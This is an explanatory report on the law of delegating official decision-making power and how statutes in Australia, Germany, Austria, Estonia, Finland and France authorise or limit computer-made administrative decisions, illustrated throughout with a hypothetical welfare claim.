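# How Legal Decision Authority Passes to Automated Systems

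## Legal power and delegation before computers

Legal authority is the power the law gives a named person or body to make decisions that bind others. For example, a minister grants a visa, a tax commissioner assesses a return, and the head of a welfare department approves a payment. Software now does part or all of this work in many places. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate committee's inquiry into artificial intelligence, cites a 2024 finding that every portfolio of the New South Wales government uses automated systems in its decisions. Some of those systems only apply a formula from legislation, while others use machine learning to make predictions. The statutes behind the decisions typically still name an official. Courts developed the law on who may use an official's power, and how far others may help, for ministers, clerks and committees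 long before this software existed.

### One power and its holder

An imaginary provision might read, "The Secretary may grant a benefit to a person if satisfied that the person is in need." The Secretary is the public servant who heads a welfare department. Someone has to reach a state of mind (being satisfied) and then choose whether to grant the benefit, because "may" allows either answer. A man who has lost his job applies. He has 7,000 dollars in the bank, all of which he owes to a hospital. Whether he is in need is a matter of judgment, and that judgment belongs to the Secretary.

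Lawyers call this a discretion, meaning a power to choose between lawful outcomes by weighing the circumstances of the case. The Secretary could reasonably see the 7,000 dollars as savings or as money already spent, and either view might be lawful. If the provision required payment to everyone over 67, the Secretary would have nothing to weigh once the man had produced his birth certificate.

Australian law starts from the principle that the Secretary must decide personally, because parliament chose the Secretary to do so. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022), a briefing for government clients, calls this principle fundamental and gives the Latin maxim for it, *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate may not delegate"). The maxim is only a presumption about what parliament meant, and in *Northern Land Council v Quall* (2020)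 the High Court of Australia confirmed that it yields to contrary signs in the language, scope or object of a statute. It has to yield fairly often, since the head of a welfare department cannot read every claim.

### Delegation in writing

Delegation lawfully transfers the exercise of a power from its holder to someone else. Statutes commonly allow it by a signed document, and Australia's Acts Interpretation Act 1901 sets out the detailed rules. The Secretary can delegate to whoever holds a given position, including a position that does not exist yet, so one page can cover every team leader in the claims branch. As the Australian Government Solicitor explains, a team leader who holds the delegation decides on her own opinion of the man's need and signs in her own name. The Secretary keeps the power and can still decide a claim herself. The team leader cannot delegate the power to her assistant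 unless a statute expressly permits it.

A case can fail solely because a delegation was not properly put in writing. *The great delegation debacle* (2006) describes disciplinary charges that a professional body in the Australian state of Victoria brought against solicitors. The man who signed the charges claimed to act as the body's delegate, but the record of his authority was a written minute of an oral recommendation to delegate. The Court of Appeal found that such a minute was not a written instrument of delegation, so he had no authority to sign and the tribunal had no jurisdiction. The court ordered the charges dismissed.

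A delegate decides in her own right, so the Secretary cannot tell her what to decide unless parliament has allowed such directions. Acting under dictation is the error of obeying someone else's instruction where the law requires one's own judgment. If the Secretary orders the team leader to refuse the man with the hospital debt, and she refuses because of that order, the refusal is unlawful.

Fettering has a similar result without the telephone call. It means unlawfully applying a fixed rule where the law requires officials to consider each case on its merits. Suppose the claims branch refuses everyone with more than 5,000 dollars in the bank. The man's claim then fails without anybody considering whether he is in need, which is the provision's only test. The Secretary may issue non-binding guidelines, and the team leader may start from a 5,000-dollar threshold, so long as she remains free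 to consider the debt and depart from the threshold.

A claimant who suspects either error can seek judicial review, which is a court's examination of whether an official decision was lawful, as distinct from whether it was the best one. The judge would ask whether the team leader held a valid delegation and whether she actually considered the man's circumstances. The judge would not ask whether a more generous officer would have paid him, and if he wins, the usual result is a fresh decision by the department. (Rights to a hearing before the decision are a separate matter, which US courts treat under the heading of due process.)

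### Deciding in someone else's name

Most officials who handle claims hold no delegation. The law lets them act under a principle from a wartime English case, *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Regulations allowed the Commissioners of Works to requisition property, and a civil servant, an assistant secretary in the ministry, decided to take over a factory. Carltona argued that a commissioner should have made the order personally. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Greene observed that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", in a passage that the UK Supreme Court reproduced in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020).

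The Australian Government Solicitor finds two grounds in that reasoning: the minister answers to parliament for what the official does, and government could not function otherwise. Strictly, no delegation occurs, a point that *The Gerry Adams judgment*, a commentary from the London barristers' chambers Landmark Chambers, takes from the standard English textbook. The official acts as the minister's other self, so in law the decision is the minister's own. Australian courts have extended the idea from ministers to senior public servants, so a junior claims officer with no instrument of delegation may be able to sign "for the Secretary", making the grant the Secretary's in law. A delegate's grant, by contrast, is the delegate's own act, although the statute that allows the delegation may treat it as the Secretary's for the purposes of that statute.

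In *O'Reilly v State Bank of Victoria Commissioners* (1983), the High Court of Australia considered how far this goes when a statute already provides for formal delegation. The Commissioner of Taxation had power to issue notices demanding information, evidence and documents. The Commissioner had delegated that power to Deputy Commissioners, who then authorised other tax office employees to act for them. A majority of the court held that the formal power to delegate did not mean that only formal delegates could issue notices. Chief Justice Gibbs reasoned that neither the Commissioner nor a deputy could deal personally with millions of tax assessments, and that requiring them to do so would cause chaos.

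So the person who decides the man's claim may neither hold the office named in the statute nor have a document that lists her position. Courts have limited this generous rule. *R v Adams* concerned a 1973 order detaining Gerry Adams without trial in Northern Ireland. The power arose where "it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. A junior minister had signed the order, and nothing showed that the Secretary of State had considered the case. The court held the detention unlawful and quashed Adams's two convictions for attempted escape. It relied on the wording, which separated making an order from signing one, on the seriousness of detention without trial, and on the manageable workload, since a later Secretary of State had managed to consider every such order himself.

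The ruling was contentious. *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, from the British think tank Policy Exchange, describes how Parliament legislated in 2023 to reverse it retrospectively. Neither the ruling nor its reversal changed the basic method, in which a court reads the statute to find out who must consider the case. For a routine benefit with thousands of claimants, that will usually be any properly authorised officer, but for a power to detain someone it may be one particular person.

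### The American presumption

US law takes a different approach. The leading case is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to determine which parts of their networks established telephone companies had to share with new competitors. The test was whether competitors would be "impaired" without access. The Commission made a provisional national finding for some equipment and let state regulators decide whether it held in their markets. It argued that it could do this because the statute did not forbid it.

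The court rejected the argument. An agency may delegate its power to its own subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise, but it may not delegate to outsiders, whether private bodies or state governments, without affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. The reason is accountability. The agency plainly remains responsible for what its subordinates decide, but when an outsider decides, the public may not know whom to blame, and the outsider may have goals of its own. *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (Stephenson, 2023) describes the earlier law as a confusing mess, with some cases forbidding such transfers and others endorsing them, and credits the opinion with putting it in order.

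The D.C. Circuit accepted that outsiders can still gather facts and give advice, and that an agency can make an outsider's approval a condition of its own permission where the two are reasonably connected. In one earlier case, a permit to drive on a federal seashore required a matching permit from the neighbouring town. In the benefit example, a contractor could visit the man at home, check his bank statements and recommend refusal, but the agency must make the decision. It may not "rubber-stamp" the contractor's view, and a vague claim to have the last word does not make the arrangement lawful. The Commission had let dissatisfied companies ask it for a ruling, but gave no assurance of when, or whether, it would respond.

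### Authority on paper and control in fact

The rules on delegation do not fully capture the difference between legal authority and practical control. Practical control is the ability to determine the outcome in fact, whoever holds legal authority. A Secretary who rubber-stamps a hundred refusals without reading them has full legal authority over those decisions but very little practical control. De facto delegation occurs when practical control shifts to someone or something that has been given no legal authority.

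Australia's High Court considered a clear example in *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023). A statute let the Minister replace a tribunal's visa decision with a more favourable one in the public interest, and only the Minister personally could use this power. In 2016 the Minister instructed officials to close requests without referring them if they judged that a case lacked "unique or exceptional circumstances". Martin Davis, a British citizen who had lived in Australia since 1997, made a request in February 2019. An assistant director assessed and closed it that May, and the Minister never saw it.

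The court declared that the official's decision exceeded the government's power, even though nobody had formally delegated anything and the government could say that the Minister's power remained untouched. Chief Justice Kiefel and two colleagues treated "unique or exceptional circumstances" as an approximation of the public interest, so officials applying that test were making the evaluation that parliament had reserved to the Minister personally. Their reasons still allow the Minister to screen out classes of case using objective criteria that the Minister chooses. This freedom applies only to a power that the Minister has no duty even to consider using. A Secretary who had to consider every benefit claim would risk fettering their discretion by screening out claims in the same way.

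An official who reads a one-line summary and accepts it can be acting lawfully, even if someone else did nearly all the work that determined the result. Under the 2009 instructions, officials put even routine first requests before the Minister as short summaries in a schedule, and the judges saw no comparable fault in that practice. They also endorsed an older judicial statement that a minister may work from a department's analysis and summary, even though the minister's view of the case will then depend heavily on the department's. But if the summary omits a fact that the minister had to consider, the decision may be invalid.

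### Five stages of automation

Software can replace the person who writes the summary, and it can also do more. This report separates five stages, illustrated here with the man who has 7,000 dollars and a hospital debt. In the last two, "decides" means only that the output takes effect as the outcome, whether or not the law counts it as a decision.

1. The software calculates. It adds up the man's income and bank balance and works out what he would receive. A claims officer looks at the figures, reads the hospital bill and makes up her own mind about need.
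2. The software recommends. The officer's screen shows "refuse: savings above 5,000 dollars". There is no outcome until she picks one, and granting takes no more effort than refusing.
3. The software supplies a default. "Refuse" already stands in the decision field. The officer can close the file and the refusal goes out under her name; to grant the benefit she has to change the entry, and perhaps write a justification or find a supervisor.
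4. The software decides, subject to override. It sends the refusal before any officer has opened the file. An official can replace the outcome later, if she happens to notice the case or the man complains.
5. The software decides, with no override. It sends the refusal, and no official can enter a different result. The man has to look outside the department for help, for example to a court.

The Parliament of Australia's chapter lists automated systems by task: software may assist with fact-finding, guide an official through the law, recommend, make an interim assessment or make the final decision. The five stages are instead organised by what a person must do to stop the output from becoming the outcome. A system's stage depends little on how advanced the technology is, so a simple subtraction can operate at stage 5 while a large machine-learning model operates at stage 2 under an officer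 who often disagrees with it. Stages can also combine, as when an unchecked calculation supplies the default on the officer's screen.

The provision can keep the same wording from stage 1 to stage 5: "The Secretary may grant a benefit to a person if satisfied that the person is in need." The instrument of delegation and the team leaders' titles can also stay the same. But practical control moves away from the officer with the hospital bill in front of her and towards whoever chose the figure of 5,000 dollars and put it in the program.

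The older law fits some stages better than others. Calculation and recommendation closely resemble the fact-gathering, advice and summaries that courts have long allowed, provided that the officer does more than rubber-stamp them. The default is harder to judge from outside, because the file looks the same whether she weighed the man's debt or just closed the window. Software that sends the refusal by itself raises a more basic problem, because the provision requires somebody to decide whether they are satisfied about the man's need, and no person has considered that question when the letter goes out. Some legislatures have responded with authorising provisions, sections of a statute that let a computer program make decisions under it.

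## Australian statutes that authorise computer decisions

In 2001 Australia's federal parliament authorised computer decisions on welfare claims and visas by adding section 6A to the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* and section 495A to the *Migration Act 1958*. The first part of section 6A lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs, under the Secretary's control, to make any decision that the Secretary may make under social security law. The second part is a deeming clause, which treats the program's output as the Secretary's decision, so if a program refuses a claim under this authority, the Secretary has legally refused it.

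Section 495A is just as broad. In October 2012 a senator asked the immigration department what authority it had to rely on a computer program for SkillSelect, an online system that invites skilled workers to apply for visas. The department cited section 495A in its written answer, *Question Taken on Notice* (2012). Parliament passed the section in 2001, before anyone had built SkillSelect. It applies to SkillSelect because it covers any purpose for which the Minister may or must make a decision or exercise a power under migration law, and issuing an invitation is one of those powers.

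Parliament has since included similar provisions in laws on social services, biosecurity, aged care (sections 582 and 583 of the Aged Care Act 2024) and veterans' entitlements. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counts 46 "instances of primary legislation" that contain authorising provisions, which most naturally means 46 Acts. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, cites the same figure as 46 separate provisions, but the number of provisions may be higher because one Act can contain several.

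Most of the Acts that authorise computer decisions refer to a "computer program", while others refer to "electronic means" or to "methods (including technologies)". Some cover only listed decisions, and others cover every step an official may take under the Act. The person in charge of the program also differs. Under section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953*, the Minister may arrange for a program to do the Minister's work, but the Secretary controls the program. According to the Attorney-General's Department, most of the software used under these clauses is fairly simple, such as a system that calculates a payment from a formula in the legislation. But the phrase "computer program" does not distinguish this kind of system from a machine-learning model.

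### A modern provision, clause by clause

The department's example of a provision with fuller safeguards is the *Telecommunications Amendment (SMS Sender ID Register) Act 2024*. A sender ID is the name, such as a bank's, that appears at the top of a text message in place of a phone number. Because scammers copy these names, the Act requires the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the communications regulator, to keep a register of names it has accepted. A business first applies for approval to take part and then applies to register each name. Sections 484J and 484K let computer programs do much of this work.

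Under section 484J, the Chair of the ACMA may arrange in writing for the use of a computer program, and may delegate that power to senior executives on the staff. The program runs under the Chair's "oversight". The Act does not define that word, but it sounds looser than the "control" required in 2001.

The program may do only what is on a closed list: grant or refuse a business approval, accept or refuse sender IDs, send the notices for those decisions, and take related steps. These decisions leave the ACMA little to weigh. It must grant approval if the application meets the requirements and otherwise refuse it. Two other powers are not on the list, so a person must exercise them. The ACMA may revoke an approval if it is "satisfied" that this would be appropriate in all the circumstances, and it may remove a name from the register if it is satisfied that the name is, for example, offensive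 or misleading.

The list can leave a little room for judgment, depending on the criteria the ACMA writes for accepting a name. The ACMA may design those criteria to keep out "spoofing" names, which the Act defines partly by what a reasonable person would be likely to believe on seeing them. Applying a criterion that repeated this test would require judgment, but checking whether the applicant's business number matched an official record would not.

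The deeming clause follows. Whatever the program does under the arrangement is "treated, for all purposes, as administrative action taken by the ACMA".

The ACMA can then replace the program's decision with its own if it is satisfied that the decision is incorrect or that the program has accepted a spoofing name. The new decision normally takes effect from the date of the old one, though the ACMA can choose a different day. The business must receive written notice within 14 days.

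The remaining duties concern openness. Each decision notice must explain the business's review rights and, if a program made the decision, state that it did. The Chair must publish a statement on the ACMA's website naming the legal provisions the arrangement covers. The ACMA's annual report must give the number and kinds of substituted decisions and the kinds of decisions the program got wrong. Section 6A contains none of these duties, so a claimant could learn from it only that a program might have decided their case.

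The ACMA has automated less than the Act allows. Its *Notice about use of computer programs for SMS Sender ID Register decisions* records an arrangement of 31 October 2025 under which programs may approve applications, but a person must decide whether to refuse those that fail the programs' checks.

### What the deeming clause achieves

These clauses treat a program's decision as an official's. This resembles *Carltona*, where a civil servant's decision counted as the minister's, except that here parliament makes the attribution in the statute. Critics sometimes call the clauses "computer delegation" provisions, but that term is wrong because the program, unlike a delegate, never holds any power.

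Attributing a program's decision to an official gives a claimant something to challenge. Australia's main judicial review statute allows challenges to decisions that are final and operative, and in *Pintarich* (2018) a federal court held that a computer-generated tax letter was not a decision because no official had reached a conclusion. A deeming clause is meant to avoid that result by treating the program's refusal as a refusal by the Secretary or the ACMA. The person then has the same review rights as if a human had refused. The 2024 Act adds refusals, acceptances and substituted decisions to the list of decisions open to review.

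It also identifies who must answer for the outcome. If the man with the hospital debt goes to court, the Secretary must defend the refusal as their own decision and cannot blame a software supplier. Brennan and colleagues want every new provision to state which "officers of the Commonwealth" are legally responsible. The phrase comes from the Constitution, which protects the High Court's power to hear cases against such officers.

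### Whether a program can be satisfied

A deeming clause establishes whose decision it is, but the decision may still be unlawful. The hardest case is a power that depends on somebody's state of mind, like the one in the imaginary benefit provision, which uses the word "satisfied". If a program refused the man the benefit under a clause like section 6A, he could argue that nobody had considered whether he was in need.

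The department could reply that parliament must have meant the clause to attribute the required state of mind to the Secretary, as well as the decision. Section 6A covers any decision under social security law, and many of those depend on the Secretary's opinion, so a narrower reading would leave much of the section with no lawful use. The man could answer that the clause only treats the Secretary as having made the decision, and leaves open whether the conditions for making it were met.

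The 2024 Act requires the Chair to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the ACMA could validly do. A note says that the program's action may still be invalid even if the Chair complies, so treating the action as the ACMA's "for all purposes" evidently does not make it valid. The rule against fettering discretion also still applies. If the program refuses everyone with more than 5,000 dollars, the deeming clause only attributes an unlawful refusal to the Secretary. The Attorney-General's Department lists this inflexibility among the risks of automating discretion.

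The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disability. As introduced, a 2026 NDIS bill expressly let the head of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for programs to take actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a "state of mind". Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised automated discretion. The bill named some powers that programs could exercise, and let the Minister add any other power under the Act by legislative instrument. To add an evaluative power, the Minister only had to be satisfied that doing so was appropriate.

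The government presented the change more modestly. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's fact sheet, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), describes computers handling "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments", with safeguards and oversight. The bill's explanatory memorandum relied on humans to oversee the final decision where a program only makes a recommendation. Brennan and colleagues replied that the bill's text did not require that oversight. They were right about the bill as introduced. Its main control on evaluative automation was an operating procedure written by the agency's head, which parliament could not disallow.

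In July the House of Representatives added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). Wording like that of the original bill removes most of the doubt about authority, because parliament has clearly considered the possibility of a program forming a state of mind. But the wording does not explain what a program must do to form one, or how a claimant could prove that it had not done so.

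### Errors that nobody notices

When a program makes a mistake that no official sees, the deeming clause formally attributes the mistake to the named official. The practical difficulty is getting someone to find it, because a power to substitute a decision is useful only once someone believes the decision is wrong. Even after officials identify an error, the Attorney-General's Department notes, most existing provisions do not oblige them to replace the decision. The 2024 Act requires the Chair to take reasonable steps, but if the Chair fails to do so, the program's decisions still stand and the Act specifies no penalty.

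The ACMA's cautious arrangement shows how errors can stay hidden. Its program can only approve, so its harmful mistakes will be mistaken approvals. A scammer whose misleading name gets onto the register has no reason to complain, and people who receive the scammer's messages will not know that a regulator's program accepted the name. The annual report covers substituted decisions, the mistakes the ACMA has caught. A low number of these could mean that the program is accurate or that the ACMA checks it infrequently.

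Wrongful refusals are easier to detect because the person refused has a reason to object, but they can still be hard to correct. Under the NDIS bill as introduced, only the agency head could substitute a decision. The head could not delegate that power to staff and had no duty to consider a request. An existing rule also stops the head from reviewing their own decisions. Brennan and colleagues feared that these provisions together would restrict internal review of automated decisions. But the bill preserved other review rights in general terms, so the effect was uncertain, and they asked for clarification.

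### The case for the device and the case against

The argument for authorising provisions begins with the volume of welfare, visa and customs decisions, a practical problem that Chief Justice Gibbs recognised for tax in *O'Reilly*. The Attorney-General's Department adds that people make mistakes a well-designed program can avoid. It cites a 2004 report in which the Administrative Review Council, a body that advised the government on administrative law, attributed errors to ambiguous and constantly changing legislation, high staff turnover, limited training and pressure of work. A program applies the same rule to everyone at once, and some applicants get an answer almost immediately, which may be all that a business registering its trading name wants from the department.

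Critics mostly object to how parliament has used these provisions. The Royal Commission into Robodebt, the unlawful welfare debt scheme, strongly criticised the piecemeal way they had accumulated. Brennan and colleagues complain that many have no safeguards. Yee-Fui Ng and Stephen Gray, two legal academics whose work the Attorney-General's Department cites, argue for safeguards at every stage, from the design of a system to the period after its decisions. They reason that a system can issue thousands of unlawful decisions before the first complaint reaches a tribunal.

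These objections are strong against section 6A, which covers a large field and sets no limits of its own. They are much weaker against the 2024 Act, which excludes judgment from the program's work and under which applicants are told what happened. They are stronger against the NDIS bill, even with its added publication duty, because the bill is broad and decisions about a disabled person's support depend more on individual circumstances than registering a sender ID does. Brennan and colleagues would generally bar automated discretion, except for decisions that clearly benefit the person affected.

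### Drafting guidance and Senate scrutiny

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (last updated 5 March 2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. Departments must consult the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a clause granting this authority. They should also seek its advice if the system might exercise discretion or make an evaluative judgment, such as deciding whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts.

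The note also requires the provision to nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for the decision. Usually a deeming clause names the Minister or the head of the agency. But where an agency has its own legal personality, the note also allows the nominee to be "the entity itself", which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for a natural person. The 2024 Act attributes the program's action to the ACMA as a body and gives the Chair the duty to supervise. The guidance is a starting point for departments. It does not have the force of law and expressly states that it is not official policy, so a court would look to the statute and the case law instead.

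The requirement for express authority applies where the system itself makes the decision. A program that recommends a refusal, or fills in a default for an officer to approve, needs no authorising provision as long as the officer really decides. That condition can be difficult to apply, as the Attorney-General's Department acknowledged in its consultation paper. The department's examples of automation with a human decision-maker include an officer who signs off a recommended decision after little or no analysis of their own. The department also suggested that some automated steps affect the outcome so much that they should carry the same safeguards as a fully automated decision.

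Senate committees that scrutinise legislation examine any clause in a bill that authorises computer decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns departments to expect the committees to check whether the program could make discretionary or evaluative decisions, whether it might fetter discretion by applying fixed criteria inflexibly, and whether the department consulted the Attorney-General's Department on the design. The committees still often rely on the Administrative Review Council's 2004 report.

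The committees' questions can lead to a public explanation of how a program will work. In September 2022, the committee for delegated legislation (rules that ministers and agencies make under an Act) published ministers' responses to its questions. The Attorney-General's Department uses these responses in its example of noise certificates for drones, which have many operators and for which a program can approve low-risk applications automatically. The committees can raise concerns and press for changes, but parliament decides whether to pass a bill, as the NDIS legislation showed.

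### Attempts at a general law

The 2004 report contained much of what reformers are still asking for. Its principles required automated systems to comply with administrative law, reflect legislation accurately, and be updated regularly as that legislation changed. It also recommended that an officer talk to a senior colleague before overriding an expert system (software that works through legal rules much as a specialist would). The report therefore advised caution about overrides, while most current proposals aim to make them easier.

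Australia has no general statute on automated decisions. In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework and a body to monitor and audit these decisions. The Attorney-General's Department then consulted from November 2024 to January 2025 on options such as risk assessments before launch, human referral for difficult cases, and publication of the business rules behind a program. The department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), a summary published in August, reports 41 submissions and broad support for explanations, human intervention and review rights. In a survey, 18 of 20 respondents thought it very important to be able to ask for a review, but the sample was too small to say much about public opinion. The department was still considering its framework.

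In July 2026 the government made a new commitment to develop rules for automated decision-making, but the rules were still to come. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reports that a framework for automated decision-making was among the government's priorities for AI safety. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* adds that the Attorney-General would lead the work within federal agencies.

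Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own version, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, on 7 September 2026. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), her statement announcing the bill, she complains that the government's fixes have covered one failing system at a time. *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliament-tracking site OPAX, outlines rules that would apply on top of existing authorising provisions. The bill would grant no new power to automate. Agencies would have to assess risks beforehand, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and keep the ability to override high-risk systems. With some exceptions, they could not automate discretionary judgments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, would gain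 audit powers, and the public would get a register of systems.

In her speech introducing the bill, quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), Chaney argued that automation can handle routine cases faster and more consistently, and free public servants for cases that need judgment. OPAX lists the bill as still before parliament, with no recorded vote. Because the government has a majority in the House, the bill cannot pass there without government support.

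### The privacy-policy duty from 10 December 2026

One transparency rule already has a start date. From 10 December 2026, privacy law requires federal agencies, businesses with an annual turnover above 3 million dollars and some other organisations to disclose certain uses of computer programs in their privacy policies. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an issues paper from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, sets out when the duty applies:

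- the organisation has arranged for a program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one;
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests; and
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The policy must then describe the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information involved. It must separate decisions that a program makes alone from those to which the program contributes substantially. The duty covers helpful decisions as well as harmful ones, so it would apply whether a program granted the man his benefit or refused it.

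The privacy duty may cover a program that only recommends an outcome, even though such a program needs no authorising provision. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, reads the regulator's later guidance as clear that the duty still applies when a person reviews the program's output. An agency therefore cannot avoid disclosure simply by having a person sign off on the decision.

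Agencies seem to need a push to disclose their use of automation. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked what 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions published on their websites under freedom of information law. Four disclosed that they used automation in decision-making. Based on outside sources, two more probably used it, and the OAIC could not tell whether the other 17 did. Some of those 17 may never have used their authority to automate, but outsiders cannot easily find out.

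The new federal duty is still weak for an individual claimant. As the OAIC acknowledges, it gives no right to contest a decision or request information about it, and it does not require anyone to tell the person that a program was involved. The man with the hospital debt could read in a privacy policy that the department uses programs to decide benefit claims, and still not know whether a program had refused his claim. Western Australia's privacy law has gone further since 1 July 2026. Bodies covered by it that use automation for significant decisions must notify the people affected, explain the process if asked, and allow requests for human intervention.

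## Authorising laws elsewhere and the line at discretion

Several European laws allow much less automation than Australia's section 6A. They let software apply a fixed rule, such as paying everyone over 67, but leave discretionary decisions to people, so an official would still have to decide whether the man with the hospital debt is in need.

### Germany's two conditions

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act sets the general rules for official decisions. Ludwigs and Velling date Section 35a of the Act to 1 January 2017. In Lexmea's online copy, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, the section allows an authority to issue a binding individual decision entirely by automatic means, provided that legislation permits it and there is "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum" (neither discretion nor a margin of assessment).

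Because of the first condition, section 35a authorises nothing by itself, and each field needs a separate law permitting full automation. One such law covers the fee that households pay for public broadcasting. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, in Bavaria's official collection of laws (Gesetze Bayern), lets the regional broadcaster issue fee notices fully automatically and repeats the limit on discretion.

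The second condition uses two terms that English-speaking lawyers often treat as one. *Ermessen* is a choice about what to do once the legal test is met, as in "may grant a benefit". A *Beurteilungsspielraum* is leeway in judging whether the test is met at all, which courts check only lightly. Examiners have this leeway when marking state examinations. In *Case 1*, a comparison in which lawyers from different countries consider an online platform's refusal of a business bonus, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) trace both exclusions to German legislators' doubts that software could weigh competing considerations fairly or interpret an uncertain term correctly. The legislators wanted full automation only where the facts lead to a single lawful outcome.

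The wording of section 35a does not quite match that aim. German courts treat most vague statutory terms as having one correct meaning, which judges can decide for themselves. A term like "in need" can therefore be hard to apply and still leave officials no margin of assessment. Read literally, section 35a would let a program apply such a term, though the legislators' reasons suggest that it should not. Some German scholars go further and would accept automation even where an official has a choice, unless the case might have special circumstances that need attention.

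According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, if an authority wrongly refuses an application and still has discretion, a German court tells it to decide again without the algorithm. They also see little reason to use machine learning under section 35a, since an ordinary program can handle "if-then" cases.

Tax and social security, which produce enormous numbers of decisions, have their own procedural codes and a different test. The tax code allows a fully automated assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The tax return must include a field where taxpayers can enter anything they think an official should look at. Using that field counts as such a reason and takes the return out of the automatic process.

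### Pressure on the German and Austrian rules

The *Modernisierungsagenda*, the German federal government's reform programme of 1 October 2025, set a 12-month target for revising section 35a and other laws to allow wider use of automation and AI. It also planned for an AI agent to check applications in a first approval procedure. To cut bureaucracy, the programme proposed giving officials wider discretion and using more flat rates and cut-off dates. Under section 35a, flat rates increase the amount of work that software may complete alone, while wider discretion reduces it.

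The next changes to the Act did not include the revision. Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), a parliamentary committee's version of an amending bill from May, rewrote the rules on electronic documents but left section 35a unchanged. In August the government sent the upper house a separate bill on AI in migration administration, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026). Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Bundeskabinett* (2026), a newspaper report on the cabinet's approval, describes a plan in which AI would help process asylum applications and a human would still make the final decision. That arrangement stays on the permitted side of the line as long as the human really decides.

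Current Austrian law is stricter and requires human approval, which explanatory notes from the Bundeskanzleramt, the federal chancellery, describe as an official act of will in the individual case. A fully automated system cannot perform such an act, so the government proposed a new legal basis in 2026. One variant of the March draft, published by Parlament Österreich, the Austrian parliament, would have let the highest responsible authority choose by regulation which matters to automate. The later government bill requires authorities to list those matters online and allows automation only in proceedings that begin after publication.

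The digital rights group epicenter.works objected in an open letter of 2 September, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026). Writing before members of parliament debated the bill that autumn, the group called for clear limits on decisions produced by AI.

Estonian law bars AI from decisions that leave room for discretion. Challengers backed by a campaign group argued in court that the forestry authority had used AI to issue felling permits. In December 2022 the Tallinn Administrative Court found that the authority had used other electronic tools, which had not excluded its staff's discretion. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf reports in the Estonian part of *Case 1* that the court added that an authority remains responsible for a decision even if a program proposes it.

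### Finland and France: who writes the rule

Since 1 May 2023, Finland's amended Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a matter automatically if, in its own advance assessment, nothing in the matter calls for case-by-case consideration (*tapauskohtaista harkintaa*). The authority may also do so if an official has already dealt with the part that does. In the benefit example, a claims officer could judge that the man is in need, and software could then calculate the payment and issue the decision.

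People must write the program's rules in advance from the applicable law, so an authority cannot use a system that derives its own rules from past cases. A person who receives an automated decision must also be able to ask the authority to reconsider it free of charge, unless the decision gave them what they asked for. The Finnish limit is more flexible than the German one because it divides a case into parts. But it depends heavily on how the authority judges, before any claim arrives, which circumstances might matter.

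France draws the line differently. A 2018 data protection law allowed authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, and opponents challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution. The Council upheld the scheme in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, reasoning that the software would apply rules and criteria the responsible authority had defined beforehand, so the authority was not giving away its power to make rules.

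The Council then barred authorities from basing a decision solely on algorithms able to "réviser eux-mêmes les règles qu'ils appliquent" (revise by themselves the rules they apply) without the authority's control and validation. The authority must understand the processing well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case.

The ruling clearly excludes a system that adjusts itself after each batch of claims. It is less clear about a model that engineers train once, test and then freeze. Such a model no longer changes, but the duty to explain may still rule it out if nobody can say why it refused a particular person. Maximilien Lanna, who wrote the French part of *Case 1*, reads the law this way and concludes that unexplainable machine learning may only support a human decision. French law also requires a notice that the decision was based on an algorithm.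 Since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision without that notice has been void.

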